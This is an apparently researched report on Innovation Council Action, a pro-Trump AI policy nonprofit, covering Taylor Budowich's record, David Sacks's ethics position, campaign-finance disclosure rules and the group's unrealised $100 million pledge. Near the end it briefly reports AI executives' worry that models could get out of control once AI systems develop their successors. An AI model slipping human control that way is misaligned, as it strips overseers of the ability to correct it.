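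In Trump's second term, Budowich became a deputy chief of staff responsible for communications and personnel, which Fox News reported gave him broad influence over White House messaging and hiring. He ran the communications, cabinet affairs and speechwriting offices, according to The Daily Beast's *Top Trump Aide Ditches the White House as Exodus Gathers Pace*. The job would have brought him into regular contact with the officials who later had to decide which outside AI group to trust.

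Budowich left the White House at the end of September 2025, apparently on excellent terms. Vice President JD Vance praised his work coordinating the cabinet agencies, and deputy chief of staff Stephen Miller called him a "cherished and loyal ally". Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, said "I hate to see him go", according to the Washington Examiner's *Top White House aide Budowich to leave Trump administration*. These tributes showed donors that he had the White House's approval, though they are not candid assessments of his work, since the White House released them itself. A month later, the official who spoke to NBC told donors that Leading the Future lacked that approval.

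### What he could offer donors and the White House

Donors to Budowich's group had little reason to worry about angering Trump. That could matter a great deal to an AI company, whose business depends on government decisions about chip exports, data center permits and federal contracts. Even if Budowich's ads were no better than Leading the Future's, such a company could see a contribution as a relatively cheap way to stay on good terms with the administration.

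He also knew where to find very large contributions. MAGA Inc. raised $305 million between the 2024 election and early February 2026, almost entirely from gifts of at least $1 million, according to the Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026). Budowich had left before that money came in, but it shows that many wealthy people were willing to fund Trump's causes. He would have needed only eight gifts of $12.5 million, the amount each of Leading the Future's four biggest early donors gave, to reach $100 million.

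MAGA Inc. and Republican candidates were still raising money from these donors, so a new AI group would have had to compete with them as well as with Leading the Future. Budowich's contacts explain why people took the $100 million pledge seriously, but they don't show that donors had committed the money.

Budowich also had useful experience running a super PAC and a nonprofit side by side, as he had done with MAGA Inc. and Securing American Greatness. The Times expected Innovation Council Action to have the same arrangement. He brought in at least one person from the earlier operation, MAGA Inc.'s treasurer, Charles Gantt, who was an officer and director of the new nonprofit in April 2026, according to Transformer.

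Secrecy would have especially suited some AI donors, because an executive could support Trump's agenda through the nonprofit without upsetting Democratic officials, customers or employees. Donors could still tell the White House about their gifts and get political credit without the public knowing. There is no evidence that anyone did this, but the arrangement allows it, which is partly why watchdogs object to dark money.

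Budowich gave the White House the control it lacked over Leading the Future, whose leaders decided for themselves which Democrats to help. He had spent years working out what Trump wanted and was unlikely to back a candidate Trump opposed. He was also close to Vance, and in November Hashim found a Vance fundraiser among Innovation Council Action's directors. The group never publicly ruled out supporting a Democrat who agreed with Trump on AI. Most outlets assumed it would favor Republicans, and given who was running it, they were probably right.

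Budowich had no background in AI. The profiles published when he left the White House describe him as a specialist in communications and fundraising, and none mentions work on technology policy. That may have mattered little for a group whose main test was agreement with the president, especially since Sacks could supply the policy arguments. It would have mattered more if the group had needed to persuade skeptical senators that a particular preemption clause was well drafted.

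### The January 6 advertising

Critics object most strongly to what Budowich did after the 2020 election. According to Popular Information, he worked with Donald Trump Jr. and Kimberly Guilfoyle, then Trump Jr.'s girlfriend, to overturn Trump's defeat. He directed more than $200,000 to radio and social media ads urging people to come to Washington on January 6, 2021. After Trump spoke at a rally near the White House that day, a crowd of his supporters attacked the Capitol while Congress was certifying the result.

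The money for the ads passed through a dark-money nonprofit. The House committee investigating the attack sought Budowich's bank records, and he sued unsuccessfully to keep them secret. The money had come from Julie Jenkins Fancelli, a Trump fundraiser and an heir to the Publix supermarket fortune.

The committee also obtained a text exchange between Budowich and Caroline Wren, who was helping organize the protests. Budowich suggested that Trump end his speech with something like "Now go march on the capital". The text is evidence that he wanted the crowd to go to the Capitol, but not that he expected or wanted violence. Paying to advertise a political rally is legal. Budowich testified in the congressional inquiry, according to NOTUS, and in the separate federal investigation into Trump's handling of classified documents.

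Critics say this history makes him unfit to run any large election campaign. Popular Information also argues that he has repeatedly used complicated structures to hide donors, first for the rally and later in the organizations around Trump's campaign. These objections concern both democracy and disclosure, so someone who agrees with the group about AI could still share them. His record does not seem to have hurt him inside the White House. Miller praised him as "one of the true MAGA faithful", probably referring in part to his loyalty during that period.

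The lawsuit might also have interested donors because it showed that Budowich was willing to go to court to protect a contributor's name, which would reassure somebody who wanted to give secretly. But it also showed that he could lose. Congress can subpoena a nonprofit's bank records, and Democrats will control the House's committees from January 2027.

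## David Sacks's government role and his ties to the group

David Sacks was the group's clearest public link to the Trump administration, but reporters disagreed about what job he held when it launched. On March 29, 2026, Macias called him a "White House AI advisor". Birnbaum wrote the next day that he was "an AI adviser to the president", while Popular Information wrote that he had "recently stepped down" as Trump's AI czar. His position matters because federal ethics rules apply only to government employees and are looser for those who work part-time.

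### His job on launch day

Sacks's formal title as czar was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto. He started around Trump's inauguration on January 20, 2025. On January 23, Trump signed an order creating the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of up to 24 people that gives advice but can't make policy. The order, published in the Federal Register (2025), makes whoever holds the special advisor's post one of the council's two co-chairs. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced the same arrangement. Sacks was in line to co-chair PCAST fourteen months before Innovation Council Action launched.

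Trump began to fill the other seats on March 25, 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*). The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) lists 13 new members, including Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and names Sacks and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios as co-chairs.

The next day Sacks said on Bloomberg Television that his time as a special government employee had run out. "I had 130 days. We've now used up that time," he said, according to PYMNTS's *David Sacks Transitions From AI/Crypto Czar to Technology Advisory Committee Co-Chair*. He added that he would stay involved by co-chairing PCAST. An administration official confirmed to Mitchell that Sacks was no longer czar (*David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*, 2026).

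One report, Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*, conflicts with this. It cites a senior White House adviser who said that Sacks would keep his czar duties. The executive order lends that version some support, because the co-chair's seat comes with the special adviser's post. If Sacks had given up the post, Trump would have needed another way to keep him on the council. But Sacks described the change himself on television, and a second official confirmed it. The Fox Business article also misdates the council's creation to that Wednesday, more than a year after Trump created it.

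On March 29, Sacks had most likely been out of the czar's job for three days and was the co-chair of an advisory council. "AI adviser to the president" was a fair description, but "White House AI advisor" was probably a little out of date. Axios was still calling him a "White House adviser" in mid-April.

Sacks may have kept much of his influence after his title changed. Bose reported for Reuters that Sacks said he would keep helping to advance the AI framework the White House had just released. The group had promised to campaign for the same framework. In September, the headline of CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still called him the "top Trump adviser on AI".

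### A part-time government employee

Congress created the category of special government employee for outside experts who serve temporarily. They may work for the government on up to 130 days in any 365-day period, and any day with more than trivial work counts toward that limit. They can keep outside jobs, and a private employer may pay them for time they spend on government business. Sacks took no government salary and remained a partner at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he co-founded in 2017.

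Democrats suspected that Sacks had exceeded his 130-day limit. In a September letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025), while he was still in the job, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and seven other members of Congress calculated that he would have reached the limit on July 25, 2025, if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. Craft had said that he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit, and the White House said it counted only days on which he worked as czar. Spread evenly over a year, 130 days is two and a half days a week, which is plausible for someone also running an investment firm. But the members of Congress noted that no public count of his days existed.

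It is less certain whether Sacks was still a government employee on launch day. During Trump's first term, outside members of the council were special government employees, according to the Department of Energy's *Advisory Committee Charter* (2019). If the current council works the same way, Sacks was still one on March 29. If he sat on it as a private citizen, the rules for federal employees did not apply to his endorsement, although they had applied to what he did as czar.

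### "We welcome its support"

Sacks endorsed the group in a written statement that accompanied its announcement. "Innovation Council will play a critical role in advancing the innovation agenda," he said, describing that agenda as "championed by President Trump and this administration". He added, "We welcome its support at this important juncture."

"We" most naturally refers to the administration, which Sacks had mentioned in the sentence before, though he could also have meant Trump's allies in general or everyone who shared the agenda. But he would have written "I" if he were speaking only for himself, and he would have had less reason to write "this administration" if he had fully left the government. Whatever he intended, donors and lawmakers probably took the statement as a sign that the White House approved of the group.

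Sacks endorsed the group and its policy goals, but he left the threats to Budowich and did not mention elections, candidates or the $100 million. His statement suggests he was thanking an outside group for its help, which is a little misleading if he had discussed the project with Budowich in 2025, as the New York Times reported.

### The directors in the Utah filing

A corporate filing tied the group more closely to Sacks. On November 6, 2026, Hashim reported that the recent filing in Utah, where the group is incorporated, listed three directors: Mark Woolway, the president of Craft Ventures; Brian Murray, a Craft partner and its chief operating officer; and Chris Applegate, who appears to be the founder of GrigsbyApplegate, a political consulting and fundraising firm. Vice President JD Vance listed Applegate as part of his finance team in 2022, and the Times reported in April 2026 that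 Applegate "oversees" Vance's relationships with donors.

Budowich, who made the $100 million pledge, was not among the three listed directors, so on paper he did not share final authority over the money. He may still have worked for the group, because a nonprofit's directors supervise it and often leave the daily work to staff. Two of the three directors worked at Sacks's firm, so together they could outvote the third.

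A spokesperson for Craft told Hashim that the firm "is not a donor or involved in the group" and that its employees may serve on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity. Neither the group nor the White House responded to him. Craft's answer is plausible, since executives often sit on boards that have nothing to do with their employers. But it covers only the firm, and leaves open whether Sacks asked Woolway and Murray to serve and whether he or anyone else at Craft gave money personally.

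Hashim called the filing "the clearest sign yet" of Sacks's ties to the group. The filing is strong evidence of a connection because people have to put their names to corporate records, and two senior colleagues from one firm are unlikely to end up on a three-person board by chance. It is weaker evidence that Sacks controlled the group, because Utah requires nonprofits to have at least three directors and founders often fill the seats with friends who do very little.

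MAGA Inc.'s treasurer, Charles Gantt, was still a director of Innovation Council Action when he signed paperwork for it on April 29, according to Transformer. The later filing does not list him among its three directors, so the board evidently changed in between. The filing therefore does not show whether Woolway and Murray were directors from the start or joined months after Sacks's endorsement, possibly because the original plan had stalled.

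Applegate's place on the board is easier to explain, since a group that needed $100 million would want someone who knew wealthy Republicans. It also links Vance's circle to the group, although there is no evidence that Vance himself was involved.

### His investments and the waivers

Most of the published criticism of Sacks concerns his investments. Section 208 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime for executive branch employees, including special government employees, to take a substantial part in an official matter that affects their own finances. The ban also covers matters that affect the finances of their spouses, minor children and business partners, or of any organization they serve as an officer, director or employee.

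The effect on those finances has to be direct and predictable. In a complaint about a different official, the Campaign Legal Center (2026) quoted the regulations, which require "a close causal link" between an official's decision and the effect on those finances. An effect doesn't count as direct if it depends on speculative events or comes only through the general economy.

When Trump chose Sacks, reporters expected him to stay out of decisions that could affect his holdings, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Names David Sacks as White House AI and Crypto Czar*. He was not required to sell those holdings. The government can waive section 208 in writing if an employee's stake is too small to be likely to influence his work. The White House gave Sacks two such waivers, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI.

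White House counsel David Warrington signed the crypto waiver on March 5, 2025. The Lever quoted its main sentence, which waives any conflict in "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". That wording covers decisions that affect a whole industry, such as a new regulation, but not a decision about one company's contract. Connie Loizos, in *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*, dated the AI waiver to June 2025, but the Times investigation *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) put both waivers in March. According to the Times, the waivers said Sacks had sold or was selling most of his crypto and AI assets and that the rest were "not so substantial" as to influence his service.

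Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto holdings, at least $85 million of which was his own, according to Fortune (2025). Sacks also sold stakes in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. But Michigan Public reported that public documents show he and Craft kept more than 400 investments in technology firms with ties to AI.

That number is hard to interpret. By 2025 most software companies used AI somehow, so "ties to AI" could describe almost any technology investor's portfolio, and a count of companies doesn't measure the value of the stakes. Some of the connections are substantial, though. Craft's investments include the AI coding startup Replit and the defense contractor Anduril, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that is critical of Sacks.

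Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" that lacked objective analysis. She told NPR (2025) that such a sweeping waiver was "like a presidential pardon in advance". Sacks replied on his podcast, *All-In*, that he had divested hundreds of millions of dollars in assets. They could both be right, since a lawyer working for the president decided that what Sacks kept didn't matter.

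Clark and Warren made these complaints before the group went public, so they weren't objecting to his endorsement. Sacks's remaining investments could gain value if the group succeeded in blocking state AI laws, which gives critics a reason to distrust his support for it. But that isn't a crime under section 208, which covers only what people do as government employees. Praising a nonprofit as a private citizen would not have needed a waiver. Advising Trump on an order against state AI laws was official work, and the AI waiver may have made it lawful.

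### What the Hatch Act forbids

Election work falls under a different law, the Hatch Act of 1939, and a section 208 waiver does nothing to relax it. The act restricts "political activity", which federal regulations define as activity aimed at the success or failure of a party, a candidate in a partisan race or a partisan political group. Campaigning for a law is not political activity in this sense. A full-time federal employee generally may not:

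- use official authority to affect an election
- ask for or accept political contributions, even at home on a weekend
- run for office in a partisan election
- take part in political activity while on duty or in a federal building.

For special government employees, the restrictions apply only while they are on duty. An adviser attending a White House meeting on chip exports can't phone a donor during the meeting to ask for a super PAC contribution, but he can make the same call from home that evening. An AI company that gets the call might find it hard to separate his fundraising from his government role.

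To narrow such gaps, Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury of New Mexico proposed the *SGE Ethics Enforcement & Reform (SEER) Act of 2025* (Warren and Stansbury, 2025). It would apply the standard ethics rules to special employees from their 61st day in government, though the rules on outside pay would start later. Most of the standard rules would have applied to Sacks for more than half of his 130 days.

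Enforcement is also weak for people close to a president. An employee who violates the Hatch Act can be fired or fined, but the violation isn't a crime. In 2019 the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates these cases, recommended that Trump fire his adviser Kellyanne Conway for repeated violations, but he kept her on.

### Applying the rules to what Sacks did

No published evidence shows that Sacks broke any of these rules. But little is known, and whether he did would depend on details such as which days he was on duty.

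Sacks's best-documented act is his endorsement of the group. It would raise a Hatch Act problem only if he gave it while on duty and Innovation Council Action counted as a partisan political group. He could argue that he was praising a policy campaign, since he mentioned no candidate or election. But the group told reporters the same day that it would support some candidates and oppose others. The statement came out on a Sunday, but he could have written it at his White House desk the week before, when he was still czar.

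A separate ethics regulation may be a bigger problem for Sacks. It bars executive branch employees, including special government employees, from using their title or position to suggest that the government endorses a private organization. The statement "We welcome its support" comes close to this. A draft showing that Sacks had approved the use of his government title would strengthen the case against him. But reporters gave him several different titles, so they may have chosen the titles themselves.

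His defenders could reply that officials often welcome outside support. Presidents thank business associations, unions and advocacy groups that campaign for their bills, and an administration that could not do so would find it hard to pass anything. Budowich's group had said it would promote Trump's framework, so an adviser who had worked on AI policy could hardly pretend to be neutral about it. This is a good defense of praising the group's policy work, but it is less convincing for an organization that also promised to punish lawmakers at the polls, because the rules exist partly to keep official authority out of elections.

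The planning is harder to judge. When Sacks and Budowich talked in the summer of 2025, both worked for the government. They could lawfully have discussed a nonprofit to promote AI policy at any time, but if they were choosing which members of Congress to defeat, Sacks could lawfully do so only off duty. As a full-time employee, Budowich could not legally ask anyone for political contributions until he left that September. According to Macias, the group began raising money after he left. Calendars or messages from that summer could show whether the two men discussed elections during working hours.

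The most serious possibility is that Sacks solicited money for the group. The Hatch Act would let him ask for political contributions while off duty, but a separate regulation restricts personal fundraising for nonprofits. It bars special government employees from personally asking for money, even in their free time, from anyone whose interests their official work could substantially affect. For the AI and crypto czar, that would include most large AI companies and many of their investors. One donor's account of such a request could establish a breach, but the group's donors are unknown and nobody has reported that Sacks asked for anything.

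There is also no evidence that Sacks directed the group's spending, or that the group spent anything on elections. As a special government employee, he was allowed to tell the group which races to enter while off duty. Section 208 would matter more if he had been an officer or director, because the group's financial interests would then count as his own, but the Utah filing does not list him as a director. Woolway and Murray, who were directors of the group while holding senior jobs at the firm he co-founded, are best placed to know whether he gave it instructions.

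## What official records show about the group's money

Innovation Council Action appears to have published no accounts, but a nonprofit that works on elections and legislation has to file with several government offices. Utah keeps the group's corporate records, the FEC receives reports on federal campaign spending, Congress keeps a register of lobbyists, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) collects a yearly tax return. No reporter who has looked at these records has found any election spending by the group.

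### Two organizations with one website

Birnbaum reported that the group was incorporated in Utah in 2025 but did not give the month. A date before late August would show that Budowich's project was under way before Leading the Future launched. On its incorporation form, the Utah Division of Corporations (2023) asks for the names and addresses of a nonprofit's first directors, but it lets founders leave out the nonprofit's main address until their first annual report.

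A new 501(c)(4) must also notify the IRS within 60 days of being established and pay a $50 fee, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an office within the IRS. Such a group is therefore easy and cheap to set up, and its existence is not evidence that donors have funded it.

Innovation Council PAC registered with the FEC in October 2025, five months before the Times reported in March that the nonprofit would probably start a super PAC. Transformer lists the committee as a super PAC. The committee gave its website as InnovationCouncil.com, which the nonprofit also used.

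As of April 30, 2026, the committee had raised nothing, spent nothing and held no cash. That period includes the month after the launch, when publicity should have made fundraising easiest. But donors who wanted the secrecy Budowich had promised would have given to the nonprofit, so the committee's empty account is weak evidence of how much the nonprofit had.

### The filings of April 29 and 30

Charles Gantt was an officer and director of the nonprofit and the treasurer of both Innovation Council PAC and MAGA Inc. A federal committee cannot raise or spend money without a treasurer, who signs its reports and is responsible for their accuracy. Professional treasurers often serve several committees at once. Gantt's roles connect the group to MAGA Inc., Budowich's earlier operation, but they don't show that Gantt had any say in strategy.

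On April 29, a month after the launch, Gantt filed to dissolve Innovation Council Action. Eleven minutes later he filed to revoke the dissolution. The next day he filed to close Innovation Council PAC, which FEC records still listed as defunct in mid-June, when Transformer reported the filings.

The most likely explanation for the eleven minutes is a mistake. Somebody told to close "Innovation Council" could easily have started closing the wrong organization, noticed, and closed the right one the next day. The group's leaders may instead have decided to shut down the whole project and then changed their minds, but eleven minutes is very little time for that. Nobody involved has explained it publicly.

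The group evidently closed the PAC deliberately, which is harder to reconcile with the pledge. It may have done so just to save work, since even an inactive committee has to keep filing reports, and it could have registered a new super PAC quickly if it needed one. But a group preparing to spend tens of millions of dollars on races would normally want such a committee, and this one closed six months before the vote. No reporter has identified a replacement.

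The group's spokesperson denied that the plan was ever tied to that PAC and said the story was the "wishful thinking" of people who kept failing to interest more reputable publications in it. Transformer replied that it had received no tip and had checked the FEC's website out of curiosity.

The shared website and shared officer make it very hard to believe that the two organizations were unrelated, if that is what the spokesperson meant. The statement is more plausible if it was about the $100 million, which Budowich could have meant to spend through the nonprofit or a later super PAC. But the spokesperson also insisted that reports about the group's spending were accurate, without naming a single ad, contribution or grant as evidence.

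### The searches in June and November

For its June article, Transformer searched federal and state government records and found no spending by the group "as far as we can tell". FEC filings listed no contributions from the group to other PACs and no campaign ads bought by it.

Transformer also looked for the group's ads on Meta and Google, which both keep public archives of political ads, and found none. These archives do include other AI groups' ads. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns. One of the ads, for the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams, came from Google's archive and was bought by Think Big, a super PAC in Leading the Future's network. A search should have found any similar ads that Innovation Council Action bought in its own name, but it could miss ads bought by a consultant or an allied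 group.

Transformer did find an active X account and a YouTube video that praised American AI companies and included a clip of Trump. The group had posted the video in late April, and by mid-June it had 15 views, which suggests the group spent little or nothing to promote it.

June was too early to judge the pledge, though. Transformer acknowledged that the group might be waiting to help Republicans in the November general election. That would have been a reasonable way to protect the party's House majority, but a poor way to influence which Republicans ran, since most of the primaries were over or nearly over.

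By November 6 the election was over, and Hashim wrote that the money "never materialized". He based this on the PAC having closed without raising any money, and added that Transformer had found no record of the group giving to other PACs. This evidence supports a conclusion about election money, but not about how much the nonprofit had in the bank, which these records would not include.

### Signs of activity in the fall

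Hashim found that the group was more active by then. In August it had sponsored an AI policy event with Breitbart News, a conservative outlet, where Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, spoke. A recent corporate filing in Utah listed three directors, so the nonprofit still existed after being dissolved for eleven minutes in April. Nicholas Elliott, the group's director of government affairs, registered as a federal lobbyist in the week before Hashim's article.

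Federal law requires registration within 45 days after a lobbyist is hired to lobby or first contacts an official, whichever is earlier. If the group met that deadline, Elliott's lobbying began in September or October at the earliest. By then Congress had several AI bills to consider, and little time remained to influence the elections. The timing is consistent with a shift from campaigns to legislation, but advocacy organizations routinely hire lobbyists, and hiring one doesn't show that the group had given up its other work.

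The registration may also produce the first official figure for any of the group's spending. An organization that employs its own lobbyists must estimate its lobbying spending each quarter, rounded to the nearest $10,000. The report for the last quarter of 2026 is due on January 20, 2027. It will cover only lobbying, so the figure could be very small even if the group spent heavily on other things.

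Reporters have not described any FEC filing by the group itself, or any tax return.

### What the group would have to report to the FEC

A 501(c)(4) has to report only certain kinds of spending to the FEC, when they happen, while a super PAC must report on its finances regularly. The broadest requirement covers independent expenditures, which openly urge people to vote for or against a candidate. According to the FEC's *Other filers*, a group that isn't a political committee must report them once they exceed $250 for a given election in a calendar year.

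Larger purchases become public within days. Until the 20th day before an election, a group must file a report within 48 hours each time its spending reaches $10,000, according to the FEC's *24- and 48-Hour Reports of Independent Expenditures* (2009). After that, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours, according to the FEC's *24-hour reports for independent expenditure filers*. The faster schedule began on October 15 for the 2026 general election. Each report lists the company paid, the date, the amount, the purpose, and the candidate the group supported or opposed. Signed contracts count toward the thresholds, so a group can't stay below them by delaying payment.

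The 24-hour rule stops applying a day before the election, so an ad that first ran on November 2 or 3 might not appear until the group's next quarterly report, which the FEC requires in addition to the rapid reports and which is due at the end of January. A group could hide a last-minute burst of ads for a few months, but $100 million would be very hard to spend in two days.

Groups must also report some ads that don't urge people to vote for or against a candidate. The FEC's *Making electioneering communications* defines an electioneering communication as a broadcast, cable or satellite ad that names a federal candidate, reaches voters in that candidate's race, and runs within 60 days of a general election or 30 days of a primary. For the 2026 general election, the FEC listed the window as September 4 to November 3. A group that spends more than $10,000 a year on such ads must report them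 by the end of the next day.

If the group had bought a television ad in October telling viewers to call a senator running for reelection and ask for a national AI law, it would have had to report the ad, even if the ad never mentioned voting. It would not have had to report the same ad if it had run in July, well away from a primary, or only on YouTube. Because the definition leaves out the internet, a group can spend heavily on online ads about a lawmaker's record without filing anything with the FEC, as long as the ads don't call for that lawmaker's election or defeat.

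Donors can also lose their anonymity through this kind of ad. In an FEC example, a company president uses a friend's $15,000 donation to make a radio ad about healthcare that names a senator. The report must include the friend's name because the friend gave the money for the ad. Someone who gives the same amount for the company's general use can stay anonymous.

### Gifts to super PACs and money in state races

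A nonprofit's gift to a super PAC can take several weeks to appear in the super PAC's reports. According to ProPublica's *Crypto Innovation*, the super PAC of that name filed its post-election report on December 8, 2022, 30 days after the midterm election. The report covered the period through November 28, 20 days after the election. On the same schedule, a 2026 post-election report would be due December 3 and cover money received through November 23.

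The evidence from November has a gap because the reports that super PACs filed just before the election covered contributions only through October 14. If Innovation Council Action had given $10 million to a Republican super PAC on October 20, Hashim could not have found the gift on November 6. FEC records would already have listed the super PAC's ads, but under the super PAC's name. The reports due on December 3 should show any such gift, but nobody appears to have published a search of them for the group's name.

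Spending on state races is harder to check because each state has its own rules and database. Leading the Future's $3 million gift to a Florida committee appeared in federal filings, as Axios reported, because Leading the Future is a federal super PAC. A nonprofit's gift to the same committee would normally appear only in Florida's records. Transformer did not list which states it had searched in June, and Hashim did not mention state campaign finance records in November. A contribution to a state committee in the fall could have gone unnoticed, especially in a state where nobody was tracking AI-related political spending.

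### The tax return due in 2027

The group's total spending should become public in its annual IRS return, Form 990. The IRS's *Annual exempt organization return* sets the deadline at the 15th day of the fifth month after an organization's accounting year ends. If the group uses the calendar year, its 2026 return would be due on Monday, May 17, 2027, because May 15 is a Saturday and the IRS's *Exempt Organization Return Due Dates* moves weekend deadlines to the next business day. The group can take an automatic six-month extension to November 15, 2027, more than a year after the election.

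The return will show how much the group raised and spent, how much it spent on political campaigns, and which organizations received its larger grants. The public copy will not name its donors. Most of the form is public by law, according to the IRS's *Many tax-exempt organizations have until May 15 to file information returns* (2019), and both the IRS and the organization have to provide it.

A return for 2025 may already exist, since the group began raising money late that year. The IRS's *Topics for tax-exempt organizations ahead of May 15* (2026) reminded nonprofits of the May 15 deadline, which an extension would have moved to November 16, 2026. If the group had received large contributions by the end of 2025, they should appear in that return. If it had taken in $50,000 or less, it could have filed a short electronic notice with no financial details. Anyone could ask the group for a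 copy, which might be the quickest way to learn whether donors had given substantial sums before the pledge.

### Dividing up a notional $100 million

How much of the pledge should appear in official records by now depends on how the group would have spent it. The following hypothetical budget puts $45 million into election-related work, which keeps the group within the limit for a 501(c)(4).

| Use of the money | Amount | Where it would appear | Public by early December 2026? |
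|---|---|---|---|
| Ads urging votes for or against federal candidates | $20 million | FEC reports, usually within two days | Yes |
| Gift to a federal super PAC | $15 million | The super PAC's FEC reports | Yes, if made by November 23 |
| Fall television ads that name a lawmaker on the ballot but don't ask for a vote | $10 million | FEC reports, by the next day | Yes |
| Other ads about AI policy | $25 million | No FEC reports, but some would be in Meta's and Google's archives | Partly |
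| Grants to other nonprofits | $20 million | 2026 tax return | No |
| Staff, offices, events and lobbying | $10 million | 2026 tax return, with lobbying costs reported in January | No |

On this budget, $45 million would be in federal records by now and $30 million would be almost completely hidden. How much of the remaining $25 million is visible would depend on where the ads ran. Anyone who searched for the advertiser could probably find a campaign on Google, but payments to podcasters or influencers might leave no public record. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* linked the group to some influencer campaigns that were probably paid for. The group would not have had to report such payments to the FEC unless the posts urged people to vote for or against a candidate.

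To keep the whole $100 million out of FEC records, the group would have had to spend nothing in the three election rows. It could still have attacked a lawmaker's record online, or on television in the summer. But Budowich had promised in March to reward and punish candidates, and the group would have given up the most direct ways of doing so.

The row for grants is the most troublesome because another nonprofit could have spent that money on elections. If the group gave $20 million to an ally, and the ally spent $8 million of it on ads against a House candidate, the ally would report the ads as its own and a search for "Innovation Council" would not find them. The grant would become public only in the group's 2026 tax return, which is not due until May 2027.

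### How much the missing reports prove

The lack of reports is strong evidence that the group ran no large campaign of its own in federal races, because the reporting thresholds are tiny compared with $100 million and the deadlines are short. The same records cover the group's rivals in detail, and Sledge used them to count $50.7 million that the two largest AI networks had spent on primaries.

A group could break the law by not reporting. The Campaign Legal Center's *CLC Alleges Dark Money Group Failed to Report Political Ad Attacking Markey* (2026) describes a complaint accusing MA Progress Action, a Boston nonprofit, of running an ad against Senator Ed Markey without filing the required report. A group that breaks the law also might not be punished. *The inside story of how the FEC investigated a dark money group*, by the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington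 (CREW), describes an earlier case. A nonprofit called Freedom Vote spent more than $3.4 million on federal campaigns over two election cycles without registering as a political committee. The FEC investigated and established what had happened, but it never made the group register.

These cases make it easier to believe that Innovation Council Action could have hidden a few ads. They are much weaker evidence that it hid $100 million, about 29 times what Freedom Vote spent. Ads work only if voters see them, and then opponents, journalists and television stations see them too. People outside the group had noticed the Markey ad, which led to the complaint. Nobody has reported seeing an election ad by Innovation Council Action.

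The evidence on gifts to federal super PACs is good through mid-October and incomplete after that. It is weaker for state races, where the only search described was in June. The lack of FEC reports is almost no evidence about spending on grants, salaries and general advocacy, since the group would have had nothing to file whether it had spent $1 million or $60 million on them.

Whether the pledge failed therefore depends on which version of it is used. If the group meant to spend more than $100 million on the midterms, as Fox reported, it almost certainly did not do so. If it meant $100 million for all its activities in 2026, as the Times reported, the records can't yet rule out that it met the pledge. That still seems unlikely, because the known activity (an event, one registered lobbyist, social media posts) would normally cost a small fraction of that sum. A large grant to another organization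 or a large unspent balance could change that judgment. An unspent balance would mean that donors had given the money and Budowich had held it back. Either would appear in the 2026 tax return.

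## What tracing of the group's online activity found

Most of Innovation Council Action's visible work in 2026 was on social media, which campaign finance records barely cover. Journalists and researchers studied the posts, and some followed the links in them to find out whether someone had paid to spread the group's message.

### Videos, clips and a policy event

The group published little in its first three months. Apart from the YouTube video that had 15 views by mid-June, Transformer found an X account that posted footage from Sacks's podcast, *All-In*, and several positive news stories about AI.

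The group was more active online by the fall. Hashim wrote in November that it regularly posted videos of Sacks, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and other skeptics of AI regulation. Sacks and Huang already had large audiences, so the group was mostly recirculating arguments that were easy to find elsewhere. Clips like these take little effort to make, and an account that posts them regularly can look much bigger than the organization behind it.

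The group probably benefited more from the AI policy event it sponsored with Breitbart News in August. The event publicized the group to a conservative audience, and a senior Pentagon official spoke there. It also took place before September's public argument over slowing AI development, so that argument can't be the only reason the group became more active.

### The argument over slowing AI

The argument began inside the AI companies. In July more than 1,000 of their employees endorsed work on ways to "pace" the development of the most advanced models. On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. His posts had 173 million views by September 25, according to *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*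 (Johnston, 2026), which also cited Blue Rose Research polling that suggested AI had grown more in importance to the public in a week than in the previous year.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. They worried that models could get out of control once AI systems began to develop their own successors. The Associated Press reported that Amodei also asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that the companies could discuss safety. Without one, competitors who agree to slow down together risk breaking the laws against cartels.

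Trump rejected the push for AI regulation, writing that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. Congress was in no hurry to regulate AI either, according to the headline of ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down on their own and to stop asking for anything in return. He wanted AI companies to be disciplined by product liability, which lets people sue the maker of a harmful product, rather than by a system of government approvals, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The conservative site Townhall welcomed this as calling the companies' bluff (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*).

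The ID numbers X assigns to posts encode the time of posting. They show that Sacks posted his warning about "regulatory capture" on the night of September 12, Washington time, and that the group posted its version on September 20. The group may have taken the argument from him, but other conservatives were also making it by then. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), published on September 18, accused the companies of wanting antitrust law suspended "so you can form a cartel".

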